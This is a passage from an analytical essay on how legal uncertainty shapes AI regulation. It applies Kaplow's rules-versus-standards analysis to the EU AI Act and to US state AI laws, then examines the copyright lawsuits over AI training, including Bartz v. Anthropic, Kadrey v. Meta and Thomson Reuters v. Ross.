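| 100 | $10.1 million | $3 million |
| 474 | $10.47 million | $10.48 million |
| 1,000 | $11 million | $21 million |
| 10,000 | $20 million | $201 million |

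A "case" here is any occasion when someone has to work out whether conduct is lawful, and most cases never reach a court. Kaplow gives the example of dry cleaning. Thousands of small shops dispose of the same chemicals, and few could discover the effects themselves, so it is better to specify the permitted methods in advance, even if hardly anyone ever sues a dry cleaner. For a chemical that almost nobody uses, the studies needed to write such a rule would probably be wasted.

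A regulator that considers only its own budget will write too few rules. If firms pay $15,000 of the $20,000 cost of each case under a standard, and the whole $1,000 under a rule, the rule saves the regulator only $5,000 a case. The regulator would need 1,800 cases to recover the extra $9 million it spent on the rule.

The most common argument against rules for AI is that they go out of date. By the same arithmetic, a rule that never needs changing pays for itself over ten years if there are at least 48 cases a year. If the regulator has to rewrite it every two years, at $10 million each time, the rule needs 258 cases a year, which an activity as common as web scraping would easily exceed. Kaplow adds that change makes standards harder to use as well, since a firm then has to predict what a court will think reasonable under conditions that nobody has seen yet. He also points out that tax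 law is full of precise provisions that legislators revise all the time.

The totals leave out how people behave. Kaplow expects rules to bring conduct closer to what the law is meant to achieve, because people who can cheaply find out what the law requires are less likely to break it by mistake or to give up something harmless out of fear. He also rejects the common view that standards fit individual cases better, because in a modest dispute neither the parties nor the judge will spend enough to consider everything relevant. A refinement that a court makes afterwards affects conduct only if people anticipated it. He allows that vagueness may be useful against fraud and tax evasion, where a precise rule shows people how to get around it.

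### A standard that hardened into a rule

A law can begin as a standard and later become a rule. Kaplow treats precedent as a partial conversion of this kind, because once a court has decided that a substance is hazardous, the next factory can look up the decision. He doubts that waiting for a case is usually sensible, since someone has to work out the answer eventually and everyone lacks guidance in the meantime. Waiting makes sense if it produces information, but a single lawsuit produces one data point, and commissioning a study would often teach more.

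The US tax test of "substantial business activities" moved from a standard to a rule without needing a court. The regulators' first version, in 2006, included worked examples and a safe harbour, a level of activity that was always enough. In 2009 they removed both and kept only the list of factors, which made the law less certain. They adopted the 25 per cent test in 2012. Raskolnikov says this history is hardly unique and that some terms in tax law have stayed undefined for decades.

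Kaplow's comparison depends on the total spent on interpretation, and a few expensive decisions can add up to as much as thousands of cheap ones. A rule can therefore be worth writing even though few companies ever make such a move. If each company and the tax authorities together spent $2 million arguing about "substantial", a rule that cost $9 million more to write than a standard would pay for itself with the fifth company.

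The 25 per cent test settled what "substantial" meant, but nobody had shown that 25 was the right number. Very few large companies have a quarter of their staff, pay, assets and income in one small foreign country, so the rule came close to a ban. Many companies later got the same result by merging with a foreign company, which the test did not stop. The certainty of the test probably made these mergers more attractive.

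### Starting with principles and moving to rules

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, recommend deliberately taking this path for frontier AI, meaning general-purpose systems at least as capable as the most advanced ones. They want lawmakers to begin mainly with standards, which they call "principles", such as a requirement that frontier systems be safe and secure. They also want regulators and third parties to closely monitor developers' compliance, and lawmakers to urgently build up regulators' expertise. Over time, they think, the law should probably become more rule-based, for example by requiring developers to follow a particular protocol when testing models for dangerous capabilities.

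They consider the choice between rules and standards separately for nine safety practices, including model evaluations, security for model weights (the files that contain a trained model) and reporting of vulnerabilities. For each one, they ask how specific the requirement should be allowed to get and who should specify it. Some requirements could already be rules, such as a deadline for reporting an incident, because setting one requires little knowledge of how to make a model safe.

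Schuett and colleagues state seven assumptions behind their recommendation. They assume that the risks are poorly understood and changing fast, and that many safety practices are still new. Developers are assumed to be in the best position to improve those practices, but to have incentives that do not match the public interest. The remaining assumptions are that regulators have limited expertise and information, that they are better at judging what a company does than at writing detailed rules for it, and that frontier developers can cope with uncertain regulation. Schuett and colleagues accept that the law might need more rules if any of these assumptions is wrong.

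Kaplow's arithmetic gives the proposal some support that does not depend on AI being hard to understand. Only a few companies build frontier models. If ten developers each faced six decisions a year about whether a release was safe enough, there would be 60 cases a year, and the $10 million rule from the earlier example would take eight years to pay for itself. Few rules about frontier models would last that long. The argument fails for deployers because there are many thousands of them and they often do much the same things.

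The plan's weakest part is supervision. It relies on regulators to judge whether each developer has met a broad principle, while assuming that they have limited expertise and information. Schuett and colleagues recognize this and therefore call for urgent investment, but a legislature can pass the principles and never fund the supervisors. Developers could then interpret "safe" for themselves. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026) mentions a warning from Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member, that the company is not on track to cut the risk of a "catastrophic" loss of control over AI to an acceptable level. If a developer's own board member thinks that, a principle without supervision looks like weak protection.

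The later move to rules may not happen by itself either. Raskolnikov's account of tax advice suggests that companies come to assume that whatever regulators have not challenged is allowed. By the time a regulator is ready to write a rule, an industry could have years of practice to defend. The assumption that developers can cope with uncertainty also fits the largest companies much better than small ones that cannot absorb the losses from a wrong guess. This is a reason to apply the principles only to frontier developers, as Schuett and colleagues propose.

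### Instructions generated by machines

In *The Death of Rules and Standards* (2017), the law professors Anthony Casey and Anthony Niblett argue that technology will make the choice between rules and standards much less important. Lawmakers will be able to state a general aim, they argue, and let prediction software turn it into a specific instruction, or "microdirective", for each person and situation. A legislature might require safe driving, and software would then work out the safe speed for a particular driver, road and weather and display it in the car. The driver would get the certainty of a rule from a law that adapts to circumstances as a standard is supposed to.

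In Kaplow's terms, they claim that both costs fall at once. The software makes each new instruction almost free to write, and following one takes no legal advice. Nobody would have to wait for a court to learn what "reasonable" meant. The market research firm's agent could ask how many pages it may request from the retailer tonight and receive a number.

This works best where people agree on the aim and can measure the result. Road safety comes close, since accidents can be counted. For the agent, someone would first have to decide how much a slower website matters compared with cheaper price data, which is most of what the parties to a scraping lawsuit disagree about. Software trained on past rulings could avoid that question by copying judges' decisions, but forecasts of rulings are least reliable in close cases, where firms most need the instruction. Casey and Niblett themselves worry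 about privacy, since the software needs a lot of information about the person it instructs, and about people losing the habit of thinking for themselves about right and wrong.

A microdirective's effect also depends on whether it is law or advice. If a court must accept that a driver who obeyed the display drove lawfully, whoever controls the software is making law, and drivers need some way to challenge it. If the court can disagree, the number on the display is only a forecast, and the driver could still be found to have broken the law. Casey and Niblett intend microdirectives to be law, but the legal tools that companies can buy today offer only forecasts.

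### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, bans some uses of AI and places detailed duties on "high-risk" ones, such as software that sorts job applications. Much of the detail consists of standards. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces the current wording, which requires a high-risk system to have "an appropriate level of accuracy". The developer must test it against "probabilistic thresholds that are appropriate to the intended purpose", and any remaining risk must be one that "is judged to be acceptable".

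Suppose a company sells a recruitment tool that wrongly rejects 6 per cent of qualified applicants. The company can measure that rate, but it cannot tell from these words whether 6 per cent is appropriate. Human recruiters might wrongly reject 10 per cent, and a rival's tool 4 per cent. The Act does not specify which comparison counts or who judges. The company must also take account of the "generally acknowledged state of the art", so a tool that was good enough when it was designed may later fall short.

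Other provisions in the same part of the Act are rules. When a system identifies someone remotely by their face or another physical trait, the deployer generally may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. The deployer can check whether it has complied by counting the confirmations.

The Act's designers expected technical standards to supply the missing figures. Despite its name, a "harmonised standard" works much more like a rule, because it is a detailed specification from a European standards body. The law presumes that a company which follows one has met the matching legal requirement. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, describes the progress of these standards. The European Commission, the EU's executive, asked for the high-risk standards in May 2023. The standards bodies missed the first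 deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one in August 2025. The first harmonised standard, which covers quality management (how a company organises its work), came out in October 2026, and the rest are still in development.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the high-risk duties, citing missing standards and the slow appointment of national authorities. The duties were to begin in August 2026 but now start on 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety law, such as medical devices.

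*A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and says that Brussels has only given itself more time. This is fair to the high-risk requirements, since "appropriate" and "acceptable" will be as vague in 2027 unless the standards arrive. It is a little harsh on the rest, because the amendment also narrows the definition of a "safety component", which decides whether AI inside a product counts as high-risk. The test now depends on whether the provider intends the system to prevent or reduce risks to health or safety, and it excludes systems meant only for convenience or efficiency. A company that makes an AI feature for a lift can apply that test with much less doubt than before.

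The amendment also clarifies a grace period. If a company has lawfully sold one unit of a high-risk system before the start date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new duties, as long as it does not significantly change the design. A developer could sell its recruitment tool to one private employer on 1 December 2027 and to hundreds more afterwards. Kaplow's analysis of legal change counts against such relief, because a tool that is unfair to applicants in 2028 was also unfair in 2027, and a developer that expects an exemption has less reason to fix it early. The best reply is that developers could hardly have built to specifications that did not exist, though Kaplow would probably answer that businesses routinely bear other kinds of uncertainty.

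Legislators can still write new standards while they postpone old ones. On 2 December 2026 a ban took effect on AI systems that produce sexual images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The central part is close to a rule. For images of adults, it covers realistic depictions of identifiable people and lists the body parts concerned. But the ban also covers general image generators if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result and the developer lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards. Under the regulation's preamble, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of such images. A developer whose filter stops 99.9 per cent of attempts cannot tell whether that is sufficient, or how it compares with other developers' current safeguards.

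The Commission has not yet asked for harmonised standards for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, and instead points developers to a voluntary code of practice from 2025. Developers can rely on the code to show that they comply, but unlike a harmonised standard, it does not create a legal presumption that they do. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed it. Meta refused, arguing in part that the code itself created legal uncertainty.

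Under Kaplow's model, this arrangement seems partly backwards. The handful of companies that make the largest general-purpose models have a long, specific code, while the thousands that make or use high-risk systems must for now work out what "appropriate" means. The EU intended to give them specifications too, but it passed the standards before the accompanying rules were ready. The EU Internet Law & Policy Blog describes the whole Act as a space for "perpetual experimentation", which makes it less stable to plan around.

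### California, New York and Colorado

The United States has no general federal AI statute like the EU's, and the states have written their own laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, begins with rules. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and puts its heaviest duties on developers with revenue above $500 million a year. A company can tell from its own accounts and training records whether it is covered. A covered company has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger.

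California leaves large developers to decide how safe a model must be. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish its own framework for dealing with catastrophic risk, which the state then enforces. This removes much of the legal uncertainty, because a developer knows what it promised. But a developer with a weak framework can comply more easily than one with a strict framework. The definition of catastrophic risk also leaves some doubt. It covers a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will "materially contribute" to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A developer who puts the chance at one in 20,000 cannot tell from the text whether that is material.

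New York's legislature first chose a standard. The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which it passed in June 2025, prohibited releasing a frontier model if doing so would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm". When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, she and the legislators agreed to amend it to resemble California's law, requiring developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 72 hours. It is due to take effect in January 2027. The change gave developers more certainty, but the state gave up the power to argue that a particular release was too dangerous, whatever the developer's plan said.

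The original text of Colorado's AI Act of 2024 required developers and deployers to use "reasonable care" to protect people from "known or reasonably foreseeable risks" of discrimination by algorithms. It applied to systems that were a "substantial factor" in decisions about matters such as jobs, loans and housing. If a manager read an AI ranking and then made up her own mind, her employer could not be sure whether the ranking was a substantial factor. To soften the standard, the drafters provided that a company would be presumed to have used reasonable care if it kept the listed records and carried out the listed assessments, although the state's attorney general could rebut that presumption. Colorado's legislators have been trying to revise the law almost since they passed it, and in August 2025 they postponed its start from February to June 2026.

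| Law | What a company can know in advance | What it cannot know |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Whether two people must confirm a biometric match | What accuracy is "appropriate" and what risk is "acceptable" |
| EU ban on sexual images without consent | Which realistic images count | Which safeguards are "reasonable and adequate" |
| California, frontier models | Whether it is covered, and when to report | How small a risk stops being "material" |
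| New York, as first passed | Whether it is covered | Which risks are "unreasonable" |
| Colorado, as first passed | Which records earn the presumption of care | When AI is a "substantial factor" in a decision |

Even if a state AI law is clearly written, a company may not know whether it will survive a court challenge. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the order criticised Colorado's by name.

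The three states' experience only partly fits Kaplow's model. California and New York regulate a few large companies, for which the model would favour standards, but they ended up with rules about paperwork. Colorado regulated a very large number of employers, lenders and landlords, and began with a standard. One explanation is that a few large developers can lobby effectively against a vague duty that might prevent a release. Legislators may also not have known how to write a rule about fair hiring or a safe model, which Schuett and colleagues would say is normal at this stage.

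### Getting an answer before acting

A firm subject to a standard can sometimes ask the authorities to turn it into a rule for one case. The best-established way is the private letter ruling, in which the IRS tells a taxpayer in writing how it will treat a planned transaction. The ruling normally binds the IRS if the taxpayer described the facts truthfully. Other taxpayers cannot cite it as precedent. The standard fee has been roughly $40,000 in recent years, not including lawyers' fees.

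Taxpayers rarely use these rulings. The IRS issues roughly a thousand a year or fewer, while it receives well over 150 million tax returns. The legal scholar Yehonathan Givati argued in 2009 that the explanation is strategic, since fees and delays do not fully account for the low use. Like disclosure on a return, a request draws the IRS's attention to a question that an auditor might never have raised, although the company gets the answer while it can still cancel the transaction. Requesting a ruling is worthwhile mainly for companies that an unexpected tax outcome would hurt badly, such as one about to split in two.

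The IRS also refuses to rule on many questions, which it lists every year. They include matters that depend heavily on the facts. This is a problem because those are the questions that standards leave open.

A no-action letter gives a company less protection. Agency staff write that they will not recommend enforcement if the company does what it has described, but the letter does not bind a court or stop a private party from suing. Staff can also stop answering requests at short notice. Companies have sent the Securities and Exchange Commission's staff hundreds of requests a year about whether they may leave a shareholder's proposal off the ballot, and in November 2025 the staff announced that they would stop answering most of those requests for the coming season.

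The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which polices consumer lending, had much less demand. In the first three years of its 2016 policy, it issued one letter, which concerned the law against lending discrimination and went to Upstart, a company that uses machine learning to decide who gets a loan. In 2022 Upstart asked the Bureau to end the arrangement early because it wanted to add new variables to its model without waiting for the Bureau to review them. This is a serious problem for advance approval of AI generally, because an approval describes one version of a system and developers may change the system every few weeks.

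Regulatory sandboxes are meant to address this difficulty by letting a company test a product under a regulator's supervision for a limited time. Britain's financial regulator opened an influential one in 2016 and accepted 24 of the 69 firms that applied to its first round. Under the EU AI Act, authorities cannot fine a participant for breaking the Act if it follows the agreed plan and their guidance in good faith, but anyone the system harms can still sue. Every EU country had until August 2026 to have an AI sandbox running, but the amendment extended the deadline to August 2027. Spain started early and chose twelve projects for its first round in 2025. The EU's AI Office is now allowed to run one too, with priority for smaller companies.

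A regulator can learn as much from a sandbox as the company does, and each test produces some of the information that a later rule would need. Sandboxes therefore fit well with Schuett and colleagues' plan. But a regulator can supervise only a few dozen companies this closely, and the others learn nothing unless it publishes its findings. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which the state created in 2024, negotiates relief company by company. One of its early agreements, with the maker of a mental health chatbot for teenagers called ElizaChat, is useful to that company but of little help to its competitors.

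Anyone who does what a safe harbour describes is protected without having to apply, so the cost per company is very low. Harmonised standards will work this way in the EU, and Colorado's presumption was a weaker version. Companies ignore a safe harbour when it demands much more than they think the law requires, and do only the minimum it describes when it demands less. Officials withdrew the inversion safe harbour in 2009 because of the second problem, fearing that it protected deals the law was meant to catch. Someone also has to write the safe harbour, which brings back all the costs of a rule. The EU's missing specifications are the clearest example.

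Companies can use ordinary guidance for small questions. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists guidelines on banned practices and on what counts as an AI system, as well as a Service Desk that answers questions. This guidance doesn't bind courts, but a company that followed it would have a good argument against a heavy fine.

None of these channels would help the market research firm much, because its main risk is a lawsuit by the retailer and no agency can promise that the retailer will not sue. The firm could ask the retailer for permission, or ask a court to declare the collection lawful before it starts. US federal courts rule on such requests only if there is already a real dispute. hiQ asked for such a ruling in 2017, after LinkedIn had ordered it to stop collecting profiles, and the case ended more than five years later.

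## Copyright and AI training as a test case

hiQ at least asked a court whether it could go on collecting data. Anthropic, Meta and other developers of language models copied first, and courts ruled years later. According to *Bartz v. Anthropic PBC* (2025), a decision of the federal trial court for northern California, an Anthropic co-founder downloaded Books3, a collection of 196,640 pirated books, in January or February 2021, when the company was only weeks old. Anthropic released its chatbot Claude in March 2023, and three authors sued in August 2024. By the time the judge ruled, in June 2025, Anthropic had released seven more versions.

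To train a language model, a developer gathers text, cleans it, converts it into numbers and runs it through the model many times, making new copies at each step. US law gives copyright owners the exclusive right to copy their work, so training on a copyrighted book without permission is illegal unless an exception applies. Developers rely on the fair use exception.

### The fair use test

Section 107 of the US Copyright Act tells courts to consider four factors:

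1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial
2. the nature of the copyrighted work
3. how much of the work the user copied
4. the effect on the market for the work, or on its value

The first factor depends mostly on whether the use is "transformative", meaning it serves a different purpose from the original. In 2015 a federal appeals court in New York held that Google could scan millions of library books without permission for a search tool that helped people find out about books and showed them only short snippets. The second factor gives more protection to novels than to computer code and rarely decides a case.

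The fair use statute gives its factors no weights, and courts may consider others, so a company cannot predict the outcome by adding up a score. In *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2025), Judge Vince Chhabria called the effect on the market the most important factor. Other judges have put more weight on the purpose of the use.

Judges must also decide how many uses there were. A company that downloads a book, stores it and trains a model on it has arguably made one, two or three uses of it, and the factors can favour different outcomes for each use. The fourth factor, harm to the market, is also hard to apply because an owner whose work someone copies without paying always loses a licence fee. If that loss always counted as harm, owners would win this factor every time, so courts count some lost fees and ignore others.

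Developers have to prove fair use, and much of the relevant evidence did not exist in 2021. For example, nobody could measure how a chatbot affected book sales before the chatbot existed. The US Copyright Office was still cautious in May 2025, when it said that some training may be fair use and some may not, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Courts Limited AI Training Fair-Use Rulings to Case Records*. This is probably correct, but it doesn't help a company much in choosing its data.

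### A judge who changed his mind

The first US ruling on fair use in AI training concerned a legal search engine. Thomson Reuters owns Westlaw, a research service whose editors write "headnotes", short summaries of the legal points in each court decision. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, trained a competing search tool on headnotes, and Thomson Reuters sued in 2020.

In 2023, Judge Stephanos Bibas largely refused to decide the case without a trial because the parties disputed the facts. On 11 February 2025 he decided most of it without one, according to Jenner & Block's *Court Decides that Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training*. The ABA Journal reported that he had changed his mind and now found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its copying was not fair use. Even a lawyer who had correctly predicted the 2023 decision would therefore have told Ross to expect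 a jury trial on issues the judge later decided himself.

The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Delaware, upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. Ross Intelligence Inc*, called the dispute "no more than an ordinary copyright case". The headnotes were creative enough for copyright to protect them, and Ross had used them for a purpose very similar to Westlaw's, hoping to compete with it directly.

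Lawyers disagree about what the Third Circuit's ruling in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* means for language models. The judges stressed that the case did not concern generative AI, as Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* notes, but lawyers expect to test the ruling's reach almost immediately. Madigan (2026) argues the position in his title, *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, for the Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders. Authors Alliance's *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) argues that the judges misapplied the merger doctrine, under which copyright does not protect wording when there are very few ways to express an idea.

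The ruling seems a weak guide to general chatbots, because Ross's tool did much the same job as Westlaw. It would be a much greater concern for a developer who trained a legal research assistant on Westlaw's headnotes.

### Two judges in one week

Judge William Alsup decided the Anthropic case on 23 June 2025. Judge Chhabria, of the same court, decided the Meta case two days later. Both companies had downloaded books from Library Genesis (LibGen), one of the "shadow libraries" that offer copyrighted books for free. Judge Alsup analysed three uses separately, while Judge Chhabria treated Meta's downloading and training together.

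| Factor | Anthropic: training | Anthropic: scanning books it bought | Anthropic: pirated library | Meta: downloading and training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | For the developer | For the developer | Against | For the developer |
| Nature of the work | Against | Against | Against | Against |
| Amount copied | For the developer | For the developer | Against | For the developer |
| Effect on the market | For the developer | Neutral | Against | For the developer, for lack of evidence |
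| Result | Fair use | Fair use | Not fair use | Fair use as to thirteen authors |

Both judges found training highly transformative, and both refused to count the fees that authors might have earned by licensing their books for training. They disagreed about competition from books that AI writes. Judge Alsup compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce competing books, and said that copyright does not protect authors from such competition.

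Judge Chhabria rejected Judge Alsup's comparison of AI training to teaching children to write. He wrote that teaching children is "not remotely like" making a product with which one person can produce countless competing works. He thought that AI-generated books could flood the market and crowd out lesser-known authors, an effect he called market dilution, and that this would make training without permission illegal in most cases. He still ruled for Meta, because the thirteen authors who sued had barely raised the point and offered no evidence of harm to their own books.

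Judge Chhabria's reply to the schoolchildren comparison is convincing because the fourth fair use factor concerns market effects, which depend on scale. But his theory is new, and its limits are unclear. Copyright has never given authors control over a genre, and human writers could legally flood the market with spy novels that copy nobody's wording.

The judges also disagreed about piracy. Judge Alsup treated building a permanent library as a separate use, which Anthropic could not excuse by later training on some of the books. He doubted that any developer could justify downloading a pirated book that it could have bought. Judge Chhabria thought that calling the downloads piracy presupposed that they were unlawful, which is what the fair use test is meant to decide. He judged Meta's downloading by its eventual purpose, training, and cited Judge Alsup's order as taking the contrary view.

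Some of the difference came from the evidence. Anthropic planned to keep its books "forever", hundreds of its engineers could open them, and it kept books it had decided not to train on. Meta's witnesses said they knew of no downloads that went unused for training or related experiments. It is therefore hard to know how each judge would have ruled on the other's case. But Judge Chhabria added that fair use does not require the fewest possible copies, so Anthropic might have done better in his court.

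Meta's victory covered only the thirteen authors and left open their claim that Meta had also distributed their books. Meta used BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that by default uploads pieces of a file to other users while downloading the rest.

Neither decision binds other judges. In New York, Judge Sidney Stein is handling a large group of cases against OpenAI, and the company and its co-defendants have asked him to rule without a trial. *AI and Copyrights* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argued in November that training is fair use and called these cases the most important chance yet to resolve the question.

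### What the $1.5 billion paid for

After Judge Alsup's ruling, only the claims over Anthropic's pirated library were heading for trial. The parties settled in August 2025 for $1.5 billion. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026 in the same court's *Order Granting Final Approval of Class Action Settlement* (2026). The settlement is the largest recovery ever in a copyright infringement suit, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026).

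The settlement pays the owners of 482,460 works that Anthropic downloaded from LibGen and the Pirate Library Mirror about $3,000 a work before costs. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies, but many fell outside the settlement, partly because it covers only books whose copyright was registered in time.

Anthropic paid because of the downloading, but the agreement covers more than that. The owners gave up all claims over Anthropic's past copying of their listed books, including copying for training. Judge Alsup had already held that training was fair use, but the authors could have appealed, so part of the payment may have been to avoid an appeal. The owners kept their claims over anything Claude writes and over any conduct after 25 August 2025.

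The size of a possible award was at least as uncertain as the result. Under US law, a court can award between $200 and $150,000 for each infringed work without proof of loss. Anthropic would have owed about $362 million at $750 a work, the most common award, and about $72 billion at the maximum. The settlement roughly equals the expected cost of a 2 per cent chance of the maximum award. The authors also had reason to settle. Judge Alsup thought their case on the downloading was strong but not certain to succeed, and Anthropic had asked an appeals court to break up the class action.

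Parts of the dispute are still in court. Writer Beware reports three notices of appeal in August 2026, two from law firms that want a share of the lawyers' fees and one from a class member who objects to the payouts and to the exclusion of unregistered books. About a hundred authors and publishers who opted out of the settlement have sued separately.

### Munich and London

Two European courts disagreed on another question, whether a trained model itself contains copies of the works. In London, the photo agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of the image generator Stable Diffusion. During the trial, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in the United Kingdom. On 4 November 2025, Mrs Justice Joanna Smith rejected its remaining copyright claim, ruling that the model did not store copies of Getty's pictures and so was not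 an "infringing copy". Getty won a small part of its trade mark claim, over watermarks that appeared in some generated images. The judge later allowed Getty to appeal on the copyright point.

On 11 November 2025 a Munich court ruled against OpenAI in a case over nine German songs, brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters. ChatGPT had reproduced lyrics in response to simple prompts. The judges concluded that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics, and that this was itself a form of copying. EU law lets companies copy works in order to analyse them for patterns, but the judges held that keeping the lyrics inside a model went beyond analysis. The ruling was not final, and OpenAI said it disagreed.

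The evidence partly explains the difference, since ChatGPT had output the lyrics and GEMA could show them to the court. Judge Alsup assumed for the sake of argument that Anthropic's models had memorised books almost word for word, but still found the training fair because filters kept the text from reaching users. A developer that trains one model for customers in all three countries therefore needs to know more than how a US court would apply the four fair use factors.

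### What the developers did at the time

Court records contain little of the legal advice that developers received, since communications between clients and lawyers are normally confidential, but they do include internal messages and testimony about where the books came from. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted to avoid a "legal/practice/business slog", and Judge Alsup found that the company could have bought books from the start but chose to take them. After obtaining Books3, it downloaded at least five million books from LibGen in June 2021 and at least two million from the Pirate Library Mirror in July 2022, knowing each time that they were pirated.

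Anthropic later became "not so gung ho" about training on pirated books "for legal reasons", but it kept the files. In February 2024 it hired Tom Turvey, who had run partnerships for Google's book-scanning project. He wrote to major publishers about licences, then let the conversations lapse. Instead, his team bought millions of print books, many used, and had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages. Judge Alsup held that this scanning was fair use.

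Meta first tried to buy licences to train on books. Its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million, but individual authors, rather than publishers, usually held the right to license books for training. Only one publisher suggested a price. In October 2022 Meta downloaded LibGen to test whether the books were useful, intending to license them or similar works if they were. In spring 2023, after the question had reached the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, Meta decided to train on the pirated copies. It then confirmed that LibGen held most of the books it had been negotiating for, and stopped negotiating.

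Meta trained its models not to repeat copyrighted text, and its own expert could not get them to reproduce more than 50 words and punctuation marks from any of the authors' books. An engineer also wrote a script to stop Meta's computers from sharing finished downloads, although it apparently did not stop them from sharing pieces during a download. These precautions reduced both the harm to authors and the evidence against Meta, so it is unclear from them which of the two concerned the company.

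Thomson Reuters says that Ross also tried to get a licence, and that when Thomson Reuters refused, Ross obtained the content through another company, LegalEase. Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model* (2026) describes this as part of Thomson Reuters' argument that Ross acted in bad faith.

Anthropic's later book purchases suggest that it could have afforded to be cautious. If buying and scanning a used copy of each book had cost $20, Anthropic could have acquired all 482,460 works in the settlement for less than $10 million, under 1 per cent of what it paid to settle. Authors would have gained almost nothing, since they earn no royalties on used books. Anthropic would have been much less likely to face legal penalties, even though its models would have learned from the same text.

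### What each side says the uncertainty cost

Ross shut down in early 2021, citing the cost of the lawsuit, more than four years before any judge ruled on its fair use defence. Anthropic told Judge Alsup that negotiating with rights holders would cost more than the licences were worth to it, and that developers would therefore either stop dealing with rights holders or stop building the technology. Judge Chhabria called a similar warning, that rulings against developers would halt AI, "ridiculous". Meta expected generative AI to earn it at least $460 billion over ten years, and he thought companies with such prospects would find a way to pay.

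Rights holders mostly complain of lost income. The thirteen authors in the Meta case all said they would consider licensing their books for training, but no company had asked them. The Copyright Alliance (2026) told the New York court that a robust market for training licences already exists and that unpaid copying harms it. Many writers covered by the Anthropic settlement complain instead that $3,000 is little compared with the $150,000 maximum, and many resent giving half of the $3,000 to their publishers. One publisher, Bloomsbury, has 14,087 titles on the list and could receive about $21 million. Anthropic is paying in instalments until September 2027, and an appeal could delay the money further.

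Unclear law caused only some of these losses. A clear rule against training without permission would also have cost Anthropic a great deal, and a clear rule allowing it would have left authors with nothing. The losses from uncertainty are mostly the costs of finding out what the law is, such as Ross's legal bills and the $101.6 million that Judge Martínez-Olguín awarded to the authors' lawyers out of the settlement fund. Authors and developers might also have agreed on licences in 2021, but it was unsettled whether authors had a right to sell them or developers needed to buy them.

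### A threshold in 2021

If Anthropic had needed at least a 40 per cent chance of being lawful before it copied anything, roughly what US tax practice expects of a position that a taxpayer does not disclose, training would probably have met that standard. The Google Books ruling was a strong precedent, and another appeals court had held in 2009 that a plagiarism checker could store students' essays without permission. In April 2021, between Anthropic's first two downloads, the Supreme Court ruled that Google could copy part of the Java programming language's code to build Android. There were also precedents against training, including a 2018 ruling against a service that let clients search and watch television broadcasts. No court had considered a machine that writes new text, but a lawyer could have defended an estimate of 50 or 60 per cent.

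Developers had a much weaker defence for downloading books from pirate libraries. In 2005 an appeals court had rejected the fair use defence of a woman who said she downloaded songs to try them before buying, and in 2017 a federal court had found the pirate library LibGen liable for wilful infringement. But a lawyer could have cited the Google Books case, in which the judges assessed Google's scans by the purpose of the search tool that used them. The lawyer would have had to guess whether a court would assess a developer's downloads the same way, and Judges Alsup and Chhabria later disagreed on that question.

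Suppose the lawyer gave a pirated download a 60 per cent chance if the court judged it together with training, and a 10 per cent chance if the court judged it separately. The overall estimate then depends on how likely the lawyer thought the first approach was:

| Chance that the court judges downloading together with training | Overall chance that the download is lawful |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0.4 × 60% + 0.6 × 10% = 30% |
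| 70% | 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 10% = 45% |
| 80% | 0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 10% = 50% |

A lawyer who believed the figure in the first row would have told Anthropic not to download the books. One who believed the figure in the second would have allowed it under a 40 per cent threshold but not under a 50 per cent one. Nothing available in 2021 could have shown which of them was right. The inputs are invented, but a real estimate would have rested on similar guesses, and copyright disputes are among the hardest civil cases to predict. An honest lawyer could have given a range of perhaps 15 to 45 per cent for the downloads, and anything more exact would have been misleading.

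Comparing the options would have been much easier than estimating the risk of each. Most copyright lawyers in 2021 would probably have said that training on purchased books was safer than training on stolen ones, even if their estimates for each differed by 30 percentage points. This is partly hindsight, since Meta later won a case involving books from the same source. But Anthropic's staff saw the difference before any court ruled, and the company therefore spent millions of dollars on print books.

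The estimates would also have needed updating. In May 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against the Andy Warhol Foundation over a portrait based on a photograph, and put more weight on whether the new work serves the same purpose as the original. The Copyright Alliance argues that this undermines many of the decisions developers rely on. Anthropic could not have undone its downloads by then, but it could have deleted the books it no longer meant to use. Keeping them was one of the main reasons Judge Alsup gave for ruling against it.

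## Duties for developers and deployers under unclear law

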